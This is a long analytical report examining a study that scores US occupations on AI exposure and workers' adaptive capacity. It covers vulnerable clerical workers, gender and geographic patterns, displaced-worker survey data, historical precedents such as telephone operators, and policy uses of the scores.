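Three points is a small distance on this scale. Assuming occupations' average Z-scores follow a bell curve, office clerks would leave the vulnerable group if one of their four measures improved by about a fifth of a standard deviation. An error in their savings figure or a slightly different definition of age could make that much difference. General secretaries are much more securely in the group, because one of their measures would have to improve by almost a full standard deviation to move them out.

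Office clerks are also close to the exposure cutoff, with an exposure of 50% against a cutoff of 46%. New exposure ratings could move them out of the vulnerable group even if their adaptive capacity stayed the same. This could happen if their own score fell, or if the scores of enough other occupations rose to push them out of the top quarter for exposure.

The apparent split in the exposed workforce also depends on office clerks. If they moved up into the middle group, that group would have about 7.0 million workers and the bottom quarter 3.6 million, close to the numbers expected if adaptive capacity rose smoothly with exposure. Professional workers would still be far better placed than clerical workers on average, but there would be little sign of an unusually large group at the bottom.

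Manning and Aguirre had to draw the line somewhere, and dividing scores into quarters is conventional, but the cutoff of 25 doesn't mark a real difference between workers. Under the rule, an insurance sales agent with a score of 24 is vulnerable, while an insurance claims clerk with a score of 30 and slightly higher exposure is not. Nothing in the research on layoffs suggests that their experiences would be noticeably different.

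The study's chart is divided at the medians rather than the quartiles, so its lower-right part covers more than the 6.1 million workers. It contains every occupation with above-median exposure and below-median adaptive capacity. That includes all 10.6 million highly exposed workers with below-median adaptive capacity, as well as people in moderately exposed jobs. The 6.1 million are the part of this group with the highest exposure and lowest adaptive capacity.

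### Other published totals

*Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by the book's editors, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, gives a third total for the vulnerable group. It reports 7.2 million for Manning and Aguirre's chapter, more than twice the 3.3 million on the NBER's page for the same chapter.

The editors don't break their figure down, but the chapter's abstract gives enough detail to compare it with the working paper:

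| | Working paper | Book chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations covered | 356 | 300 |
| Highly exposed workers | 37.1 million | 34.7 million |
| Above the median for adaptive capacity | 26.5 million | 23.9 million |
| Below the median | 10.6 million | 10.8 million |
| Of these, vulnerable | 6.1 million | 3.3 million |
| Vulnerable share of the workforce covered | 4.2% | 2.5% |

The two versions give nearly the same number of highly exposed workers in the less adaptable half of the workforce, but different numbers for those near the bottom. A policymaker who used the published totals for vulnerable workers could plan for twice as many people with one version as with the other.

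It is unclear which set of figures is older. The NBER (2025) lists the paper among those presented at a workshop at Stanford University on 18 and 19 September 2025. The working paper is dated 9 January 2026, and its NBER page describes the book chapter as forthcoming. The book therefore came out later, but Manning and Aguirre may have calculated the chapter's figures first, because publishers often settle the text of a book many months before it appears. The chapter's page gives no date for its abstract and no reason for the difference.

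The editors' figure of 7.2 million may be older than both. They cite a 2025 version of the chapter and say the book's papers come from the September conference, but they don't say which draft they used.

The group's membership seems to have changed as well as its size. Papanikolaou, commenting on a draft in September 2025, wrote that the vulnerable workers were concentrated in customer service, administrative and clerical jobs. Customer service representatives are not among the 15 least adaptable exposed occupations in the January paper, so by then they either scored at least 37 or fell below the exposure cutoff.

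The 6.1 million figure is the easiest of the three totals to check, because Manning and Aguirre published the score and employment of every occupation used to calculate it. Anyone who disagrees with their cutoff can recalculate the total with a different one.

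## Women and the places with the most vulnerable workers

About 86% of the 6.1 million vulnerable workers are women, according to Manning and colleagues, who took the gender shares from Lightcast's employment data. That is roughly 5.2 million women and 850,000 men. By comparison, women make up almost half of the US workforce, according to the National Partnership for Women & Families, an advocacy group.

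### Where the 86% comes from

The adaptive capacity score does not include sex, and a man and a woman in the same occupation get the same score. The 86% share of women reflects who works in the ten vulnerable occupations, most of which are clerical. Office clerks, secretaries and medical secretaries make up 82% of the group, so they largely determine the figure. Women would have to hold 83% of the jobs in those three occupations to bring the total to 86%, even if they held every job in the other seven. If the other seven were evenly split between men and women, the share would have to be 94%.

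According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent distribution of employed people by occupation, age, and sex*, 15.1% of employed American women worked in clerical jobs (office and administrative support) in 2025, and the share was about 18% in the oldest age groups. Sex can therefore affect the score indirectly, because an older workforce lowers it. Lower pay, or anything else that leaves women with less savings, would also lower the score through its savings measure.

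Mark Muro of Brookings made the same distinction in CBS News' *AI poses bigger threat in jobs with more women, study finds*. He said the result had more to do with "what women do in the economy rather than what they are".

The CBS headline is broader than the finding. Many jobs that women mostly do, such as nursing and childcare, are not among the ten. Women make up 86% of the workers in vulnerable occupations, but most working women are not in those occupations. The study covers about 145 million jobs. If women hold almost half of them, between 7% and 8% of working women are in vulnerable occupations, compared with about 1% of working men.

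Manning and colleagues give the gender split only for the vulnerable group, which is 86% women, so we also don't know how many women are among the 26.5 million highly exposed workers with above-median adaptive capacity. If women hold half of the 37.1 million highly exposed jobs, the 5.2 million vulnerable women would be about 28% of highly exposed women, and the other 72%, or 13.3 million, would be outside that group. Under 5% of highly exposed men would be vulnerable, so a highly exposed woman would be about six times as likely as a highly exposed man to be in the vulnerable group.

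### Men's and women's employment since 2017

In October 2026 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organization, published *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith, 2026), which compares changes in men's and women's employment with their jobs' exposure to AI. Smith used the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the US unemployment rate, to compare employment in 2017–2019 with employment from January 2023 to June 2026, leaving out the pandemic years in between.

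Pew scored 480 occupations from 0 to 3.5 on how much generative AI could do or help with their important tasks. Construction laborers scored 0.70, bank tellers 1.64 and accountants 3.09, according to *Men see stronger job growth than women in AI-exposed occupations, Pew finds* (2026), a news report on the analysis. Pew then compared job growth for men and women within the same occupation and checked whether the gap was wider in more exposed occupations.

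Men's employment tended to grow 6.3% more with each additional point of exposure, for example in an occupation that scored 3 rather than 2, while women's grew only 0.2% more. In Smith's model, men's employment falls by 4.9% and women's by 0.1% at the bottom of the scale. At the top, men's rises by 17.8% and women's by 0.5%. The overall gap therefore comes from men's gains in exposed jobs, with no general loss among women.

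There were losses among women without bachelor's degrees, as Adkins (2026), in *Women's jobs show greater vulnerability to AI than men's*, reports:

| Education | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| High school diploma or less | +8.8% | −9.5% |
| Some college | +3.6% | −6.0% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | +0.8% | +0.7% |
| All workers | +6.3% | +0.2% |

*Change in employment for each additional point of AI exposure, from Pew's analysis. The two figures for people with bachelor's degrees are not statistically significant.*

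The 8.8% figure for men applies to fairly few people, because men without degrees mostly work in less exposed jobs such as truck driving and construction. Women without degrees more often work as secretaries, receptionists and customer service representatives. The losses in Pew's data therefore seem to fall on much the same kind of worker that the GovAI and Brookings study classes as vulnerable.

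Pew does not conclude that AI caused the gap. The first period ended almost three years before ChatGPT's release, so the gap includes the effects of anything that changed during the pandemic, such as remote work and early retirement. And Pew's scores measure what AI could do, not how much employers use it.

Clerical jobs were disappearing well before generative AI. In 2000, 11.9 million women worked full time in office and administrative support, according to *Employed full time*, a series of official figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes on FRED. The number fell to 9.1 million in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and to 8.6 million in 2024, so about 84% of the decline had happened by 2022.

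Rising education could also explain some of the losses among women without degrees. If a secretary with a high school diploma retires and her employer replaces her with a college graduate, employment falls in one row of the table and rises in another, even though the job still exists.

Researchers at Stanford University and the payroll company ADP reached a different conclusion about the gap between women and men, using a second dataset on workers aged 22 to 25. *Stanford and ADP have new payroll data on Gen Z women* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in the least exposed fifth of occupations, young women's employment grew by 1.3% a year after late 2022, compared with 2.7% for young men. In the most exposed fifth, employment shrank by 4.5% a year for women and 2.5% for men. Women did worse in both groups, by 1.4 and 2.0 percentage points, and the researchers concluded that the gap was "not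 noticeably correlated with AI exposure".

They attribute most of the difference between young women and young men to the jobs they hold. In their data, 43.8% of women and 32.4% of men worked in the most exposed fifth of occupations. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the full paper from the same project, found that women work in more exposed occupations than men at every age. Within the most exposed fifth, a larger share of men than women had technical jobs such as software development. The paper also warns that ADP's data overrepresent exposed occupations, especially for women.

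Both analyses may be right. Pew included workers of all ages and used a baseline from before the pandemic, while the Stanford comparison starts when ChatGPT appeared. If the gap in exposed jobs mostly opened between 2019 and 2022, Pew would detect it but the Stanford researchers would not, and generative AI could not have started it. Monthly figures for workers of all ages, split by sex and exposure, would help settle the question.

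### Exposure in lower-paid women's jobs

Exposed workers tend to score higher for adaptive capacity, largely because they have more savings. That may be less true of the jobs women do. Cerquitelli (2026), in *When AI Enters the Workplace, Who Faces Greater Risks?*, found that AI exposure in mostly male occupations was generally highest in skilled, well-paid work, but in mostly female occupations it was about the same in low-paid and high-paid jobs.

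Cerquitelli also found that women's occupations were more exposed to language models, while men's were more exposed to AI innovation more broadly. The GovAI and Brookings study measures only exposure to language models, so a broader measure might put fewer women in the highly exposed group. Cerquitelli suggests that women in low-paid jobs may face more automation and lower wages, but this is based on combining the exposure results with earlier research, not on tracking what happened to those women.

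If Cerquitelli's pattern holds in the United States, the correlation of 0.50 between exposure and adaptive capacity should be weaker among occupations that employ mostly women. Anyone with all the scores and the gender shares could check this by calculating the correlation separately for those occupations and for the rest.

*Global Automation Atlas* (2026) reports that across countries, women's jobs are more exposed than men's to automation that replaces labor, largely because of the occupations women work in.

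### Secretaries and earlier office machines

New office technology once created clerical jobs. *The Past, Present, and Future of Office Work* reports that typists and secretaries grew from less than 0.5% of US employment in 1900 to 3% in 1950, as the typewriter spread. Typewriters made written records cheaper to produce, so businesses wanted more of them, and someone had to operate each machine.

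Secretaries fared less well with computers. Allison Elias, a professor at the University of Virginia's business school, studied secretarial work between 1960 and 1990 for her book *The Rise of Corporate Feminism*. She told the Washington Post, in the article that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted, that secretaries often hoped new machines would free them for higher-level work and help them advance, but that employers often expected them to do more for the same pay or less.

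Elias also argues that the women's movement unintentionally made things worse for secretaries. According to her business school's summary of the book (UVA Darden, 2023), campaigns for equal opportunity and promotion on merit lowered the standing of "pink-collar" work. Elias expects clerical workers to have little say in how employers use AI and few good jobs to move to.

Her history is mainly about women who kept their jobs, and the adaptive capacity score does not cover them. If a secretary's employer uses AI to give her twice the work at the same salary, she is worse off even though she keeps her job.

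Many others did lose their jobs. Carrazana reports in *The women who power America's offices are making themselves AI-proof* that about 645,000 clerical jobs disappeared between 1983 and 1987. Karen Nussbaum, who co-founded the clerical workers' union 9to5, recalls fearing that employers would keep a few administrative assistants and move everyone else into large pools of closely monitored, routine work.

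One laid-off administrative assistant described a similar split today to Carrazana, based only on her own job search. She said jobs that paid $70,000 to $80,000 three years ago now pay over $100,000, but employers may want one or two people where they used to want four or five. Carrazana also cites research finding that earlier technology helped college-educated women in administrative jobs move into better-paid ones. Women without degrees may not be able to make the same move, and they are the group losing ground in Pew's data.

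### What happened to the telephone operators

Telephone operators are a clearer case, because machines replaced them on a known date in each city. In 1920, operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for American women. Over the next two decades AT&T, the dominant telephone company, installed dial equipment that let callers place calls without an operator. By 1940 it had mechanized more than half of the network.

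Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used the differences in timing to study the effects. When a city switched to dial, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. These jobs had made up about 2% of employment for the young, white, American-born women whom AT&T mostly hired.

To find out what happened to the operators themselves, Feigenbaum and Gross traced them from one census to the next. Women are hard to follow in old records because most changed their names when they married, so they used family trees from a genealogy website. When a city switched, they compared its operators with operators in cities that did not, and with other working women of the same age, race, marital status and neighborhood.

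Ten years later, the operators in cities that switched were less likely to be working. Those who had jobs were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. Some had found other work in the telephone industry, while others, especially older women, had left the workforce. The effects would probably have been larger if fewer women of that era had stopped working as they got older anyway.

The next generation did much better. Young women who came of age after the switch were as likely to have jobs as those who came of age before it. More of them became typists and secretaries, and others went into lower-paid work such as serving food. Feigenbaum and Gross found no evidence that wages fell. Most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which suggests that businesses found new work for people who would otherwise have become operators. Feigenbaum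 told the Post that he sees the history as "somewhat hopeful".

The history of telephone operators is more hopeful for the daughters of today's clerks than for the clerks themselves. Most of the harm fell on women who were already operators when the job was automated, and the adaptive capacity score likewise covers people already in the job. Today's clerical workers are also older than the operators were, and older operators were more likely to stop working.

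Even the next generation's recovery depended on conditions that may not hold this time. It was weaker in manufacturing cities and in places hit hard by the Great Depression, where employers had less need for additional office workers. Dial telephones also replaced one narrow kind of work and did not replace typing or filing, whereas the jobs most similar to a clerk's are probably exposed to AI too. However, Feigenbaum and Gross point out that operators' jobs disappeared more abruptly than most jobs at risk today are likely to, so current workers may have more time to adjust.

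### College towns and state capitals

Manning and Aguirre also mapped the share of workers in vulnerable occupations, those with high exposure and low adaptive capacity, in each of 927 metropolitan areas and smaller urban areas. The share averages 3.9% and ranges from 2.4% to 6.9%. The average is slightly below the 4.2% for the whole workforce, possibly because it leaves out rural areas.

College towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Stillwater, Oklahoma, have some of the highest shares of vulnerable workers, as do state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois, and Frankfort, Kentucky. Universities need many office workers to enroll students, pay staff and run departments. State governments employ secretaries, clerks, tax examiners and eligibility interviewers. One employer can account for much of the job market in a town like Frankfort, so these workers make up a larger share of it than they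 would in a big city with a more varied economy.

Shares are low in the technology centers of San Jose (2.9%), Seattle (3.1%) and San Francisco (3.4%). Manning and Aguirre say the highest shares cluster in the Mountain West and Midwest, but the pattern is loose, since three of the six college towns and capitals they name are in Texas, Oklahoma and Kentucky.

The map shows where people in vulnerable occupations work, but not how hard it would be for them to find another job there. A secretary in Laramie has the same adaptive capacity score as one in San Francisco but far fewer employers nearby, so the differences between places are probably larger than the map shows.

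Even so, the shares vary little. In 90% of the areas, between 3.1% and 5.2% of workers are in vulnerable occupations, because nearly every town has schools, clinics, insurance offices and a local government that employ clerks. Large cities therefore have the largest numbers of vulnerable workers, even where the share is low. A metropolitan area with two million workers and a share of 3.1% has 62,000 vulnerable workers, while a town with 20,000 workers and the maximum share of 6.9% has 1,380. The Brookings summary says that vulnerable workers "are concentrated in smaller metropolitan areas", which is true of the share of local jobs but not of the number of workers.

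The narrow range also means that clerical job losses would probably look different from the factory closures of recent decades, which eliminated a large share of the jobs in some towns. Even if all the vulnerable workers in the worst-affected area lost their jobs, 93% of the area's workers would be in other occupations, and their spending would help keep local businesses open. But losses spread thinly across the country are easy to overlook, because they may not make the news as a factory closure does. Muro told the Post that the most vulnerable workers "may be out of sight and out of mind".

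## What happens to people who lose AI-exposed jobs

If the adaptive capacity score works as intended, people who lose clerical jobs should recover less well than people who lose managerial and professional ones. Administrative support occupations average 36 on the score, and professional and managerial occupations average 73. In recent data, people who lost clerical jobs did recover less well, but the difference was smaller and less consistent than the gap in scores would suggest.

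### Clerical and professional workers after a layoff

Every two years the government asks people who lost jobs in the previous three calendar years whether they are working again. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 66.1% of those who had held the lost job for at least three years were working again in January 2026. Another 18.3% were looking for work, and 15.7% were neither working nor looking.

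The table compares the two groups and adds the previous survey's results from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 5. Long-tenured displaced workers by occupation of lost job* (2024).

| Survey | Time in lost job | Type of lost job | Reemployed | Unemployed | Not in labor force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Any | Office and administrative support | 65.8% | 27.8% | 6.4% |
| January 2026 | Any | Management and professional | 71.3% | 17.9% | 10.8% |
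| January 2026 | 3 years or more | Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 29.5% | 6.7% |
| January 2026 | 3 years or more | Management and professional | 65.3% | 20.7% | 14.0% |
| January 2024 | 3 years or more | Office and administrative support | 68.4% | 17.0% | 14.6% |
| January 2024 | 3 years or more | Management and professional | 63.1% | 18.1% | 18.8% |

The top two rows fit the score best. Displaced office workers were 5.5 percentage points less likely to have a new job than displaced managers and professionals, and almost 10 points more likely to be looking for one. The reemployment rates understate the difference because more of the managers and professionals had stopped looking, and some had presumably retired. Among people still in the labor force, about 80% of the managers and professionals had found work, compared with 70% of the office workers.

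In the 2024 survey, by contrast, office workers with at least three years in the lost job were more likely to be working again than managers and professionals. An occupation's typical savings, age, skills and location change little in two years, so a score that predicts the 2026 results should have predicted the 2024 results too.

Small samples probably explain some of the reversal. The survey covers about 60,000 households, or roughly one in 2,200, so fewer than 150 people represented the 316,000 office workers who had lost long-held jobs by January 2026. That gives their reemployment rate a margin of error of at least 8 points. The 10-point gap in unemployment among all displaced workers is harder to attribute to chance.

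Other results in the survey don't fit the score well. Manning and Aguirre describe sales workers as having limited adaptive capacity, yet 72.1% of displaced sales workers had new jobs, a slightly higher share than among managers and professionals. Among people who lost long-held jobs in professional and technical services, an industry that includes law, accounting and software firms, 31% were unemployed. These firms employ many of the exposed professionals whom the score ranks as adaptable, but they also employ secretaries.

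The occupational groups are also too broad for a precise test. Most administrative support workers are in occupations outside the vulnerable group, and "management and professional" includes nurses and teachers as well as programmers. The individual survey responses record more detailed occupations, so researchers could test this more precisely by pooling several years of responses and matching each lost job to its occupation's adaptive capacity score.

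Pay is harder to check because the Bureau publishes it by industry, not occupation. Of the people who lost long-held full-time jobs and found full-time work again, about 49% were earning at least as much as before, down from about 62% in the previous survey. About 27% were earning at least 20% less. These figures exclude people who had found only part-time work or no work.

### Age and sex in the same survey

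The survey supports the age measure more clearly. Among people who had lost long-held jobs, 72.9% of those aged 25 to 54 were working again, compared with 57.3% of those aged 55 to 64 and 38.6% of those 65 and over. The gap of almost 16 points between the first two groups is about the same as Farber found for the Great Recession.

About three-quarters of that gap comes from people who left the labor force. Among those still working or looking for work, 80% of the younger group and 72% of the older group had jobs. Some who left had wanted to retire, and others had given up after a failed search, so the true disadvantage of being over 55 is probably between 8 and 16 percentage points.

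The Bureau describes the reemployment rates of men (68.0%) and women (64.0%) as similar. Women were more likely to be unemployed (21.7% versus 15.1%), but that gap shrinks to 1.5 points when people who had held the lost job for less than three years are included. These results give little reason to add sex to the adaptive capacity score.

### Longer searches after losing an exposed job

Pierfrancesco Mei, an economist at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, used the same survey to compare people displaced from AI-exposed jobs with other displaced workers. Mei analyzed the answers of more than 15,000 people who lost jobs between 2016 and 2025. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, Mei found that people displaced from exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find new work and were about 10 percentage points more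 likely to be unemployed a year after losing the job.

In Goldman's data, workers who lost jobs in highly exposed occupations recovered more slowly than other people who lost their jobs. This fits poorly with the central result of the GovAI and Brookings study, which is that highly exposed occupations tend to have higher adaptive capacity. That result implies that their workers should, on average, recover better.

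Savings could account for some of the delay, since people with money in the bank can afford to search for longer. But people who hold out for a good job should not end up in a worse one. In Goldman's study of earlier waves of technology, which Fortune (2026) reported in April, displaced workers also searched for about a month longer, yet their earnings losses on returning to work were more than 3% larger than those of people from more stable fields. Many moved into more routine jobs that required less analysis and less dealing with people. It is not yet clear whether the pay of people displaced from AI-exposed jobs will follow the same path.

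Goldman says people end up in worse jobs because the technology that eliminated their old jobs also made their skills less valuable to other employers. The adaptive capacity score doesn't measure that loss. A web designer might be young, have savings and live in a large city, and still find that every employer there wants fewer web designers. The score may therefore be better at identifying which people displaced from exposed jobs will do well than at comparing them with everyone else.

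Goldman's long-run results, based on records of individuals going back to 1979, support that narrower use. Over the ten years after losing a job to technology, younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much in real earnings as other workers. People who had spent less time in the lost job also did better, and Mei thinks this is because their skills were less tied to one occupation. Age, location and transferable skills are three of the four parts of the adaptive capacity score.

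The recent data show a similar difference by age. People aged 35 and over who lost exposed jobs took about five weeks longer than other displaced workers to return to full-time work, while those under 35 took about three weeks longer. The younger group also held fewer temporary jobs before then. Goldman considers it too early to compare people by education or location.

The new figures are less certain than they look. If job losses were spread evenly over 2023 to 2025, the survey would include only about 1,100 people who lost jobs in 2025, and only some of those jobs would have been in exposed occupations. The interviews took place in January 2026, when almost no one who lost a job in 2025 had reached the one-year mark. The 10-point difference must therefore depend on very few people or on a statistical projection.

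We also don't know whether AI caused these job losses. Goldman classifies people by how exposed their lost job was to AI, so a programmer whose employer ran out of money counts the same as one whose employer bought an AI system. Lichtenberg cites a tally of announced layoffs in which employers blamed AI for 120,136 job cuts through September 2026, about 21% of the total. Employers may overstate or understate AI's role, but they attributed most of the cuts to other causes.

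### Young people who were never hired

The largest effect that researchers have linked to AI so far is on young workers who may never have had an exposed job to lose. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tracked employment at a fixed set of firms that use the payroll company ADP, with 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They found that by June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment among people the same age in less exposed jobs.

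The 19% is the gap that opened between employment in more and less exposed occupations, not the share of these young workers who lost their jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, young people's employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. If employment in each group started at 100, it ended at 89 and 110, and 89 is 19% below 110. Nearly half of the gap therefore comes from growth in less exposed jobs.

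The exposed jobs shrank mainly because firms hired fewer young people. Layoffs and resignations contributed little. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and one possible reason is that AI can replace knowledge from books and courses more easily than knowledge gained on the job. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to support their own work.

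Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these results as early signs and do not claim that AI caused them. Employment in more and less exposed occupations had sometimes diverged before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap narrows when they account for how much education an occupation requires, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer jobs.

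Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same problem in unemployment and did not find it. They used the monthly government survey through August 2026 to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer in school. They focused on June, July and August because graduates' unemployment is nearly two percentage points higher then than in the rest of the year.

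Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in the summer of 2026 compared with the previous four summers. It also did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. The official rate misses graduates who want a job but haven't started looking, so Fairlie and Wu also calculated a rate that includes them. That rate was almost two percentage points higher, but it did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

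Both findings can be true. A graduate who can't get a marketing job and works in a restaurant instead lowers employment in exposed occupations without raising unemployment. The two studies also cover different people, since the payroll figures include young workers without degrees, while the unemployment figures include graduates looking for any kind of work. And if hiring has been weakening gradually since 2023, the summers Fairlie and Wu used for comparison already reflect some of that decline. Their result is good evidence against a sudden surge in graduate unemployment, but it doesn't rule out a slow shift into worse jobs.

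The adaptive capacity score is of little use for either group, because it describes people who already work in an occupation, and someone no firm has hired doesn't have one. Software developers score highly partly because the typical developer has substantial savings, which a 23-year-old looking for a first programming job probably doesn't have. The skill and location measures are somewhat more useful to her, because they give a rough idea of which other jobs might use her training and how many employers are nearby.

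The age measure counts a young workforce as an advantage, which could be misleading here. If employers respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners, young people are harmed most but don't appear in layoff statistics, because they were never hired. An occupation could then have a very high score and still be a bad one to try to enter.

Reduced hiring may matter for clerical jobs as well. Office and administrative workers were about 9% of the people displaced from 2023 to 2025, though they make up about 12% of the workforce in the GovAI and Brookings study. Clerical employment has been falling for two decades, so employers may be shrinking these jobs partly by not replacing people who retire or leave. If so, fewer secretaries would face the kind of layoff the score is about, but those who did would find fewer openings. Either layoffs or reduced hiring could have caused the losses that Pew found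 among women without degrees.

### When many related jobs shrink at once

Manning and colleagues' main caveat is that their evidence comes mostly from isolated layoffs, after which other employers were still hiring for similar work. In a city with 10,000 clerical jobs, for example, 1,000 clerks might retire or move away each year and be replaced by 1,000 newcomers. If one insurance company closes and lays off 100 clerks, 1,100 people compete for about 1,000 openings. Most will find a job, and those with better skills or more time to search will tend to do best.

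Now suppose every employer in the city adopts the same AI system and cuts clerical jobs by 15% in a year. They eliminate 1,000 jobs by not replacing people who leave and another 500 through layoffs. The 1,500 people who left or were laid off are then looking for clerical work, and there are no openings. Those with savings can still pay the rent, but waiting longer doesn't help if nobody is hiring. Good clerical skills help only if employers in other lines of work want them.

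Most real cases would be in between, with some openings but too few. A worker's advantages would then help her mainly at the expense of other applicants. The score might still predict who gets the remaining jobs, but it could not show how many people would be left without a job.

The research behind the score could also understate losses when many people are displaced at once. Athey and colleagues, for example, compared displaced workers in Sweden with people whose workplaces stayed open. This method works well when the second group is unaffected. But if AI lowers pay and hiring throughout an occupation, people who keep their jobs lose out too, and the comparison misses the loss both groups share.

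Closures may also be a poor guide to AI job losses because a firm that replaces some of its clerks with software would be abolishing positions. In the January 2026 survey, 70.1% of people who had lost long-held jobs because their employer closed or moved were working again, compared with 63.8% of those whose position or shift had been abolished. A firm that cuts a few positions chooses whom to let go, so other employers may suspect that it kept its best people, which they have less reason to suspect when a whole office closes and everyone leaves.

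Job losses from AI could also come in bursts. Joseph Briggs of Goldman found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Goldman's research on earlier technologies found that the lasting damage was worse for people who lost their jobs in a recession (Wallace, *Losing your job to AI doesn’t just lead to unemployment*).

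The timing of job losses could matter as much as the total. The GovAI and Brookings study covers roughly 145 million jobs, so if AI displaced one in 11 workers, about 13 million people would lose their jobs. Spread evenly over ten years, those losses would add about 1.3 million a year to the roughly 2.5 million workers already displaced annually in the United States, an increase of about half. If most of the losses came in a two-year recession, they could add more than 6 million a year at a time when employers were hiring least.

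Brynjolfsson and colleagues have so far found no evidence of widespread job displacement. In their data, total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 6% across all occupations. Most people who lose an exposed job today can still look for similar work elsewhere, and the score is best suited to that situation.

A broader decline could also change which laid-off workers have the most trouble finding work. If AI reduced demand for both software developers and data analysts while hospitals and local governments were slow to automate their offices, a developer might struggle more than a medical secretary, even though the developer has a much higher score.

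## Using the scores to decide who gets help

Manning and colleagues propose three uses for the scores. Governments could collect more data on workers with low adaptive capacity, consider the scores when funding help for displaced workers, and use them to decide who qualifies for some transition programs. Mistakes in deciding who qualifies would do more harm than mistakes in collecting data. Surveying too many secretaries wastes a little money, but a laid-off worker who is denied help because of her old job title may be unable to pay the rent.

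### Data collection and budgets

Collecting more data is the safest of the three. GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* also recommends frequent data on AI adoption, better tracking of job changes and focused studies of vulnerable workers. GovAI's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* proposes ways for the Labor Department's AI Workforce Research Hub to gather and analyze such data.

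The government's survey of displaced workers is one place to start. Interviewing about 600 office workers who had lost long-held jobs, instead of fewer than 150, would halve the margin of error on their reemployment rate, to roughly 4 points. To check the scores, though, the extra interviews would have to include people from both low-scoring and high-scoring occupations, so that the two groups could be compared after a layoff.

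Vulnerable workers are spread fairly evenly across the country, so using the scores to divide money among places would have a limited effect. If the government divided a fund by the number of vulnerable workers instead of by total employment, most urban areas' shares would change by no more than about a third.

### What an occupation's average hides

Using the scores to decide eligibility is harder, because a program has to make decisions about individuals. Computer network architects score 99, so a program for low-scoring occupations would exclude all 177,000 of them. That makes sense for the 30-year-old architect in San Francisco whom Manning and colleagues describe, but much less for the 56-year-old who has only worked at one small company. The same program would accept a 30-year-old office clerk with good savings in a large city, because office clerks score 22.

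A program that selects people by occupation therefore makes two kinds of error. It misses people who need help but worked in high-scoring occupations, and it spends money on people who would have managed without it. The first error could be very large, because the ten vulnerable occupations employ only 6.1 million of the 37.1 million highly exposed workers. Suppose that half the people in those ten occupations would struggle badly after a layoff, compared with a fifth of other highly exposed workers:

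| | Would struggle | Would cope |
|---|---|---|
| Ten vulnerable occupations | 3.05 million | 3.05 million |
| Other highly exposed occupations | 6.2 million | 24.8 million |

*The employment totals come from the study. The shares who would struggle are invented.*

The program would miss two-thirds of the people who would struggle, and half of those it covered would not need it. If only a tenth of the workers it left out would struggle, it would still miss about half of the people who need help.

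Manning and Aguirre suggest that research on individuals could identify vulnerable people more precisely. Once someone has lost a job, an agency can do some of this itself by asking her age, where she lives and how long she held the job. Savings are harder to use, because checking bank balances slows payments and may put people off applying, and a savings limit penalizes people who saved. Occupation is quicker to check, which is presumably why Manning and colleagues say the scores could "streamline" eligibility. Occupational averages are also more useful before anyone has lost a job, such as when a state is deciding which workers to offer career advice.

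The study counts an occupation as vulnerable only if it is highly exposed to AI, which creates another problem for eligibility. A program that used this definition would exclude the roughly 30 million people in less exposed occupations that also score in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity. If one of them and a secretary both lose their jobs, it is hard to justify helping only the secretary. Exposure might still matter if it meant similar jobs were disappearing elsewhere, but the 2023 ratings don't measure that. A fairer rule would use adaptive capacity alone, though it would cover about six times as many workers.

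### Does retraining work?

A program that chose the right people would still be worthwhile only if its help worked. The most relevant US evidence is *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York published in August 2025. In it, Benjamin Hyman of the New York Fed and three university economists studied the main federal job training program, which pays for courses ranging from nursing degrees to data analysis.

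Their records cover more than 1.6 million spells of training from 2012 to 2023. The economists paired trainees with people who had received only help with their job search. The two people in each pair had left the program in the same year, came from the same broad occupational group and had similar AI exposure. The economists also matched them as closely as they could on age, sex, education and other characteristics. The matched sample contained 108,215 training spells.

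Exposed trainees gained about $1,470 a quarter in earnings, in 2010 dollars, over the three quarters after they left the program. That was an increase of about 14%, but the gain was about 25% smaller than for trainees from the less exposed half of occupations.

Trainees who aimed for AI-intensive work gained $1,039 a quarter, 29% less than the $1,470 average for all exposed trainees. Hyman and his coauthors describe this shortfall as a penalty compared with more general training. But the average includes the trainees who aimed for AI-intensive work, so the difference between the two kinds of training may be larger than 29%.

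Caseworkers decided who could enter training, so the trainees may have been more motivated or more promising than the people they were matched with. The economists argue that selection was partly a matter of chance because it depended on which caseworker a person was assigned. The two groups also had similar earnings before the training, even though they weren't matched on earnings. This reduces the concern, but caseworkers could still have chosen people for enthusiasm that doesn't appear in the records.

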